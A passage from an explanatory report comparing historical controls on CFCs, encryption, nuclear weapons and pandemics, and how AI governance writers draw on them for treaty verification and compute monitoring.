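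Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam factories in China were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. Global CFC-11 emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018.

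Ozone scientists could catch this because CFC-11 lasts for about fifty years and mixes through the whole atmosphere. A few stations can therefore measure the world's total, even when every government's accounts look correct. Scientists need nearby stations to find the source, however, and it is still unclear where the rest of the increase came from.

The same weakness now affects HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Measured emissions are higher than countries report, and in November 2026 the members asked for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

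### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The chemicals already in the air take decades to break down, and their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives an estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

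The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone loss more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

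Newman also led a 2009 simulation in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because some countries would have cut back without it.

### Did substitutes make the agreement cheap?

In 1987, industry had substitutes for only some uses of CFCs, though people often explain the treaty's success by saying that substitutes already existed. Spray cans had them in the 1970s, but nobody was yet selling a good replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and cut back the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if governments gave it a reason to invest. The treaty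 then created the market for them. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with chemicals derived from citrus fruit, or change their methods so that the boards needed no cleaning.

DuPont expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, and it preferred an international limit to an American law that would not bind its European rivals. But it changed its mind later than these motives suggest. In early March 1988 it was still telling US senators that drastic cuts were unnecessary. It promised to stop making CFCs later that month, after an international panel reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too.

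The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on national self-interest in a 2007 article excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He argues that complying would have paid off for the United States even if no other country did. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated the cost at about $21 billion and the benefits of acting alone at more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Unlike the states in the arms race described earlier, the most important country stood to gain by holding back alone.

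So the agreement was cheap compared with the harm it prevented, partly because substitutes kept costs down. But governments had to commit before most of those substitutes existed. If refrigeration without CFCs had proved impossible, the later deadlines would have been much harder to keep.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Until the 1970s, almost all of its serious users were governments. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. This method later made shopping and banking over the internet practical.

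The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared that it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer recounts that it tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of a scientific meeting that it might break arms export laws, and Congress held hearings. The agency then consulted academics, who agreed that some security review of their research was reasonable. Scientists could still refuse to submit papers, but few were working on encryption and companies weren't yet selling many encryption products.

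The law also classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a licence. By 1992 companies could easily get permission only for software with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second takes about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and more than two years to try every 56-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. So the government was letting companies sell foreigners encryption that it could break.

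In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free encryption program with 128-bit keys. A friend helped post it online, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon, then dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad and foreign readers could type or scan into a computer.

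### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Telephones would contain a government-designed chip, called Clipper, which encrypted calls with 80-bit keys. Two agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. The chip worked like this:

1. Before a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and a locked copy of the key for that call.
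2. A 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data, was supposed to prove that the block was genuine.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
4. Police listening in could read the serial number, obtain the two halves of that chip's key and unlock the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so someone could keep sending random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average, and the user then had strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

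The flaw was embarrassing, but Clipper would probably have failed even without it. Civil liberties groups and software companies had opposed the chip from the start, and few foreign customers would buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Clipper was also voluntary, so a criminal could use PGP instead, which was free.

### Courts, companies and the end of the rules

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and an appeals court did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. Other judges had sided with the government, including in a case brought by Philip Karn, an engineer,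 over a computer disk containing code that he could freely export as a printed book. The Supreme Court never settled whether code was protected speech.

Companies put more pressure on the government because American restrictions were losing them sales to foreign competitors. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries. A committee of the National Academies had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and the administration moved most products off the munitions list that year. In January 2000 it let companies export ordinary encryption software with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few countries.

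Vermeer thinks the controls very probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, probably the people the NSA cared about most, could still get it. Companies that obeyed the law often sold weaker products or maintained two versions, so the controls mainly burdened ordinary customers.

Some of the harm from the export rules came later. To comply with them, engineers had built support for weak "export-grade" keys into the software that secures websites, and much of it stayed there long after 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including the NSA's own, into using these keys. The researchers could break one in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Vermeer also links the practice to a flaw revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services. One of its codes had nominally 80-bit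 keys but only 32 bits of real strength, so a computer testing a billion keys a second could try every possibility in about four seconds.

### Why one control held and the other failed

| | CFCs | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Anyone who could program |
| Product | A gas made in factories and shipped in tanks | Software that people could copy for free |
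| Substitutes | Did the same job for most users | Weaker encryption, which did the job badly |
| Commercial interest | The largest maker expected to sell replacements | Software companies expected to lose sales |
| Detection | Air samples showed total emissions | Copying left little trace |

Since the two products differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most, though events within each case help a little. Clipper was a physical chip from a single supplier, and it still failed because people had a better product they could copy. CFC-11 was a physical gas, and illegal factories still made thousands of tonnes of it before scientists noticed. Governments therefore cannot always control a physical product, but inspectors can close the factories that make it. Emissions fell when the Chinese government shut factories, whereas nothing prosecutors did to Zimmermann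 could recall the copies of PGP. PGP ran on a home computer, but a government may have more success with copyable software that needs a scarce physical input, as advanced AI needs specialised chips.

Vermeer blames the failure on a loss of agreement. In his account, the controls worked while the NSA consulted academics and broke down when it shut companies out of its decisions. Shutting them out probably made the dispute more bitter, but better consultation would not have removed its cause, which was that few people needed encryption in the 1970s but every bank and online shop needed it by the 1990s. Foreign programmers also had no part in any American agreement and no reason to respect one.

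The two controls also required different sacrifices. Ozone loss threatened everyone, including the people who had to buy new refrigerators. The encryption rules made people's messages less secure so that the US government could read other people's. American consumers boycotted spray cans before their government acted on CFCs, but tens of thousands of Americans signed a petition against the Clipper chip.

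## Nuclear treaties and pandemic rules, 2001 to 2026

At the end of the twentieth century, limits on nuclear weapons and the international effort against epidemics were among the best examples of collective control. Both have since weakened. The United States and Russia no longer have any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, and the rules for reporting epidemics worked badly when COVID-19 appeared.

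### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. This removed a reason to build more missiles. A country that wants 100 warheads to get through needs to launch 200 if its enemy can stop half of them.

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. He wanted a defence against small arsenals such as the one North Korea might build. Russia responded by dropping an agreement to ban land-based missiles with several warheads. The two countries still agreed to further cuts in 2002 and 2010, so the end of the treaty did not start an arms race straight away.

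In 2018 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, presented several new weapons as his answer to American missile defences. One was Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that tracks arsenals, reports a claimed test flight of more than 14,000 km in 2025. Putin might have wanted such weapons anyway, but missile defence gave him a good argument for paying for them. The United States is now planning a much larger defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

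### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb in October 2006.

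The inspectors had caught the false declaration, but no government could make North Korea stop. The United States had been able to pressure South Korea and Taiwan because it protected them. It had much less to withhold from North Korea, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. China supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel but did not want the North Korean government to collapse.

Iran was more open to pressure because it needed to sell oil. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran shut down about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. It also agreed not to enrich above 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, and let inspectors monitor its uranium from the mine onwards. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

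The limit was so low because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so about 140 kg of it contains 1 kg of uranium-235. The same amount is contained in 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, 1.7 kg at 60 per cent, or 1.1 kg at 90 per cent, which is suitable for a bomb. A country with a large stock at 60 per cent has already removed nearly all the unwanted material. American officials estimated that under the 2015 limits Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before.

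President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran observed the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and inspectors lost track of the material.

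Trump was right that the agreement would only have delayed Iran, since its limits on enrichment would have ended in 2031. But leaving the agreement brought the danger forward by more than a decade. Other governments may have noticed that Iran was bombed while it was in the NPT and had no nuclear weapons, and that nobody has bombed North Korea since it built them. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warns that some world leaders are promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

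### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, collapsed in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile. From 2014 the United States said Russia had tested the missile at a forbidden range, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials had to rely on intelligence they were reluctant to publish. They also disliked that the ban did not apply to China, which had built many such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI.

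That left New START, signed in 2010, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but for the treaty's last three years each had to judge the other's compliance mainly from satellites and other intelligence.

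New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

China's growing arsenal complicates a treaty between only the United States and Russia. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. If it reaches 1,000 by 2030, the United States will face two large nuclear rivals, while a treaty like New START would limit it to parity with only one. China's stockpile would still be only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian one, so a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. Russia wants any wider treaty to count British and French weapons too.

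No binding agreement has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may be a small sign of progress. But the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

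### Warheads and the NPT in 2026

SIPRI estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired weapons that had not yet been dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen every year for decades, but it is becoming a misleading measure of progress because it falls whenever the United States and Russia dismantle retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because dismantling is slowing while countries deploy new weapons faster. France announced an increase in March 2026 and, like Britain, will no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

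Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third review in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to their resistance to disarmament as well as the war with Iran.

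The conference's president called the result disastrous, but the treaty does not depend on these documents. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, and members still had to keep their promises and accept inspections. By the 2026 conference, North Korea was still the only country to have announced its withdrawal, and no other country had built its first bomb since then. The controls on countries without nuclear weapons still work best.

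The halt in nuclear testing has also largely held. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because several of the countries that must ratify it first have not done so. Its network of monitoring stations operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's tests. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a full nuclear test this century, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. At the 2026 conference, American diplomats tried to remove support for the test ban from the draft, but most other countries kept it in.

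### Reporting an epidemic

Until 2005 the international rules on epidemics covered only a short list of diseases, much like the sanitary conventions of the nineteenth century. SARS, a new respiratory disease, showed the weakness of such a list in 2003. It was not on the list, and the Chinese government concealed the outbreak for months. In 2005 WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now required governments to do the following:

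- Assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours, and tell WHO within 24 hours if it might become an international emergency.
- Answer within 24 hours when WHO asks about an outbreak it has heard of from another source.
- Build the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect outbreaks.
- Avoid restrictions on travel and trade that go further than the health risk justifies.

The regulations had no inspectors and no penalties. WHO could ask questions and declare an emergency, but it could not enter a country without permission.

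On 31 December 2019, WHO staff saw reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January. By then Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus, but officials had told them not to publish the results. A team in Shanghai released a sequence without permission on 11 January. The government did not confirm until 20 January that people were infecting each other. Local officials, like Hamburg's leaders in 1892, had reasons to keep an outbreak quiet, and they reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about it.

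WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel requested by WHO's members later concluded that WHO could have done so about a week earlier. The panel was more critical of governments, many of which did little in February despite the warning. South Korea was an exception. After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, it had changed its law so that new tests could be approved quickly in an emergency. Preparedness on paper was less useful. In 2019 an index of 195 countries ranked the United States and Britain as the two best prepared for an epidemic, but both had higher death rates than most rich countries in the pandemic's first year.

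The rules also gave governments little reason to report honestly. The smallpox campaign had paid people who reported cases, but when scientists in South Africa quickly reported a new coronavirus variant, Omicron, in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from the region within days.

### COVID-19 deaths and vaccines

WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal years, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. Governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. Many countries don't record deaths reliably, so WHO estimated theirs with a statistical model. India rejected WHO's estimate for the country, which was almost a third of the total.

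Vaccines greatly reduced the harm. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths they prevented in 185 countries in the year from 8 December 2020:

1. They adjusted a model of the epidemic until it matched each country's record of deaths. This told them how easily the virus was spreading at each point in the year.
2. They removed the vaccines from the model, kept everything else the same and ran it again.
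3. They counted the extra deaths.

Vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths based on reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. The second figure is 63 per cent of the deaths the model projected without vaccines. The estimates exclude China because its large population would have dominated the result.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that everything else would have stayed the same without vaccines. If deaths had risen sharply, people would have stayed at home more and governments would have brought back restrictions. The model therefore probably overstates the lives saved, though it also leaves out the harm those restrictions would have done. The estimate also depends on the assumed death rate. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) used a lower rate and estimated that vaccines had saved only about 2.5 million lives by the end of 2024, which is still a large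 number.

### Why poor countries waited for vaccines

By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Watson's team estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by then.

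Rich countries ended up with far more vaccine than they needed partly because they had to place orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Suppose there are five candidate vaccines, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. A country that orders enough of one for everybody has an even chance of getting nothing. If it orders enough of all five, its chance of getting at least one that works rises to 97 per cent, but on average it will receive two and a half times what it needs. Ordering all five makes sense for each country, but when they all do it the result is wasteful, because factories can make only a limited number of doses in the first year.

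An international scheme called COVAX tried to get countries to share the risk by buying vaccines together, but rich countries signed their own contracts first, and COVAX had to wait behind them. It also depended heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic got worse. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses that year but delivered fewer than half.

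The rich countries' orders did some good for everyone because they paid for factories and trials before the vaccines were approved. No elected government was likely to ask its elderly citizens to wait, but many countries then vaccinated healthy young adults while health workers elsewhere had no protection. Rich countries also had less to gain from helping than they had with smallpox, because COVID-19 vaccines stopped people from spreading the virus only for a short time and could not eradicate it.

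### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. It is the second treaty of its kind in WHO's history, after one on tobacco in 2003, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. Countries that join must make plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, and have policies for attaching access conditions to the research they fund. They must also work towards a supply network for medicines and vaccines. The agreement does not let WHO order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

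Many of these duties are weak. Governments must carry them out only as far as their laws and resources allow, and they face no penalty for failing. The campaign group Third World Network complains that the article on prevention leads only to non-binding guidance and guarantees no funding. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes how negotiators argued to the last day over whether companies should have to share their technology. They settled on sharing by mutual agreement.

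The most concrete promise is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines as they made them, and donate at least half of that share. In exchange, they would get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs. The bargain goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford.

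Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which they have still not finished. The agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex, and then 60 countries must ratify it. On 22 May 2026, WHO's members gave themselves another year. They reported progress after a ninth round of talks in November, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds before the new deadline in May 2027.

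Much of the argument is about genetic sequence data. A company once needed a physical sample to begin making a vaccine, and the laboratory that supplied it could set conditions. In January 2020, companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines from a sequence that anyone could download. Companies that download sequences anonymously are hard to compel to give anything in return, but restricting access could slow research in an emergency. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts but differ over where to keep the data and when a company's obligations should begin.

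The United States will not be part of it. It completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, after stopping its funding and removing its staff. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from other governments. The last complaint has some basis, since WHO praised China's openness in early 2020 while privately doubting it. But leaving reduces US influence over reform and deprives WHO of its largest donor.

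WHO's members had more success with the older rules. In 2024, before the United States announced that it would leave WHO, they strengthened the International Health Regulations, adding a higher level of alert for pandemics. *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), by the Independent Panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19, calls the changes significant. The American government later rejected the changes.

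### Why controls wear out

Rivalry contributed to most of these failures but does not fully explain them. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they worked together against smallpox and when they signed the ABM Treaty. Limits became harder to keep when China, a third power outside the original bargain, grew strong enough to matter.

Domestic politics made the agreements easy to leave. The United States needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but in practice a president can withdraw without asking the Senate. Barack Obama never submitted the Iran agreement to the Senate, where he did not have the votes. Trump campaigned against the agreement before he won in 2016, so its collapse was partly a result of democratic control. If there is a 15 per cent chance in each four-year period that some essential member decides to leave a treaty, the chance that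 it lasts forty years is 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20 per cent.

People also forget the danger, though this is harder to show. There was no protest like the 1982 nuclear freeze march when New START expired. South Korea's quick response to COVID-19 in 2020 suggests that a recent scare helps. But remembering a disaster does not always strengthen the institutions meant to prevent the next one. The United States left WHO while people still remembered COVID-19 vividly, and gave WHO's response to the pandemic as a reason.

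New technology can make a rule less useful without changing it, as genetic sequencing did with rules on control of virus samples. Something similar may be happening with nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are adding AI to the systems that process warnings and suggest responses. Countries increasingly agree that a human must make any decision to launch. But an officer with a few minutes to decide may simply accept the computer's recommendation, and the nuclear states have not agreed on what human control would require.

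## How writers on AI have used these precedents

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, brought the signatories together, according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

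The statement ranked dangers without proposing a way to control AI, and epidemics and nuclear weapons would suggest very different methods. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objected even to the ranking. It warned that treating AI like a nuclear attack, which does its damage suddenly, could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggested nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war, as a closer comparison.

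The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded a group that campaigns on risks from AI, contrasted AI with fire in *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that people learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing extinguishers, alarms and fire brigades. With nuclear weapons or very advanced AI, he argued, even a single mistake could be too many, so people have to plan ahead.

Tegmark is right that trial and error works when people can recover from the failures. Cities learned from fires because each fire left other cities standing. Many AI failures are also local. If a hospital's AI system misreads scans, other hospitals can hear about it and check theirs. His argument applies to failures nobody could recover from, such as permanently losing control of a system more capable than people. Engineers may still learn something from smaller failures, as the US military did from the faulty chip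 in 1980, but only if a catastrophe would have similar causes.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Most writers looking for a precedent have turned to nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it to give advice about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. The rest covered four areas:

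- The early years of a technology. Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying that AI developers can't put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to hold back their rivals.
- International security. One model of a technology race finds that spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers who think their system is safer release it sooner.
- International institutions and treaties, especially the IAEA.
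- Safety regulation within a country. Some writers want AI developers to prove that risks are below a set level, as operators of nuclear power stations must.

Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation the most optimistic. A national government can order a company to report accidents or buy insurance, but nobody has that authority over sovereign states.

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually point out that AI is software, is built by private companies and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks nuclear history can still help. Writers can use its concepts, such as deterrence, to describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. They can also learn from approaches that failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude from the Baruch Plan that countries will reject a proposal that locks in a rival's lead. The history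 also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting the world's uranium under international ownership.

Her method of choosing works favours this conclusion. The review covers works that study a nuclear case in detail and draw recommendations from it, and a writer who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would probably not produce one. Also, a precedent for making a bold proposal does not show that other governments would accept it.

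### Vermeer's rule

In his study for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The model he recommends for an AI system depends on how dangerous the system is and what people need to build it.

| Kind of AI | Suggested model |
|---|---|
| Could do serious, widespread harm; takes great resources; depends on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology, with a broad international system |
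| Poses little risk | The internet |
| Could do great harm but is easy to obtain | Perhaps genetic engineering; be cautious about copying the encryption controls |

The rule is sensible, but the same AI capability can move from one row to another. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, matching it would cost about $400,000, which a small company could afford. International control would then have delayed the capability's spread without preventing it.

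Vermeer's suggestion is weakest for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. The rules on genetic engineering and embryo research worked best where few people wanted to break them. But AI companies already have many customers, and a tool that could help someone attack a computer network could also help the network's owner defend it.

### An IAEA for AI

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, have also used the agency as a model.

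These proposals often say little about what the inspectors would do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives a more detailed example, an agreement between the United States and China about training, the computing work that produces an AI model:

1. Each country declares in advance any training run that will use more than a set amount of computing.
2. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing centres keep records of how they use their chips, in a form that shows any tampering.
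3. A jointly run secretariat compares those records with lists of chips and other evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for access. The two countries have already agreed what counts as a serious breach and what will happen after one.

These steps resemble the IAEA's declarations, accounting, seals and inspections. But Daley's agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, and both could keep building more powerful systems. He thinks they might want such warning if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that thought it could turn its lead into permanent dominance would have little reason to take part. In 1946, American officials who expected a long nuclear monopoly likewise saw little reason to make concessions.

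Daley worries most that solving one inspection problem can make another worse. Closer inspection reassures a rival but also exposes secrets. If two countries limit inspection to protect those secrets, they remain unsure about each other, and opponents of the agreement at home can demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating but also helps them work out a company's training methods from records that were only meant to show how many chips it used. Chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing the details would reduce this problem.

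However, how much doubt to accept is a political question that no technical advance will settle. In 1963 the American demand for seven inspections and the Soviet offer of three were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley points out that neither number came from seismologists.

The IAEA is also an imperfect model for the proposed AI agency because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, not the five recognised nuclear states. An AI agency would be most useful in the United States and China, whose position in AI resembles that of the nuclear states. Inspections under the INF Treaty are a better precedent because they took place inside both superpowers. But they covered missiles that both governments had agreed to destroy, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to give up advanced AI.

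Hatz found other common objections, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed of AI development. Many of the writers she reviewed therefore prefer to combine features of several international bodies.

### Chips and enriched uranium

Because inspectors can't easily judge what software is for, many proposals concentrate on the chips that train it. Hatz describes two influential papers. Baker (2023) studied how governments checked nuclear agreements. He argued that AI treaties could become no harder to check than nuclear agreements if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) stressed that chips are physical objects with few suppliers, so they offer a chokepoint that data and algorithms do not.

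A rough estimate shows why large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a treaty covers any run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run at the limit would take about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. The chips would need a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity, which other countries could look for.

Inspectors would also need accurate records of the chips. If a country owned a million such chips and inspectors could not find 3.2 per cent of them, the missing chips would be enough for a secret training run. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

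Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to find than uranium in one respect, because they give off no radiation. A limit on computing power would also have to change over time. Physics determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. But chips become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands, so a country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind even if it had hidden some old ones.

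The comparison with uranium no longer holds once someone has trained the model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a phone. Inspectors may notice that 25 kg of uranium-235 is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A company can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a group that could never have trained the model may still be able to run it.

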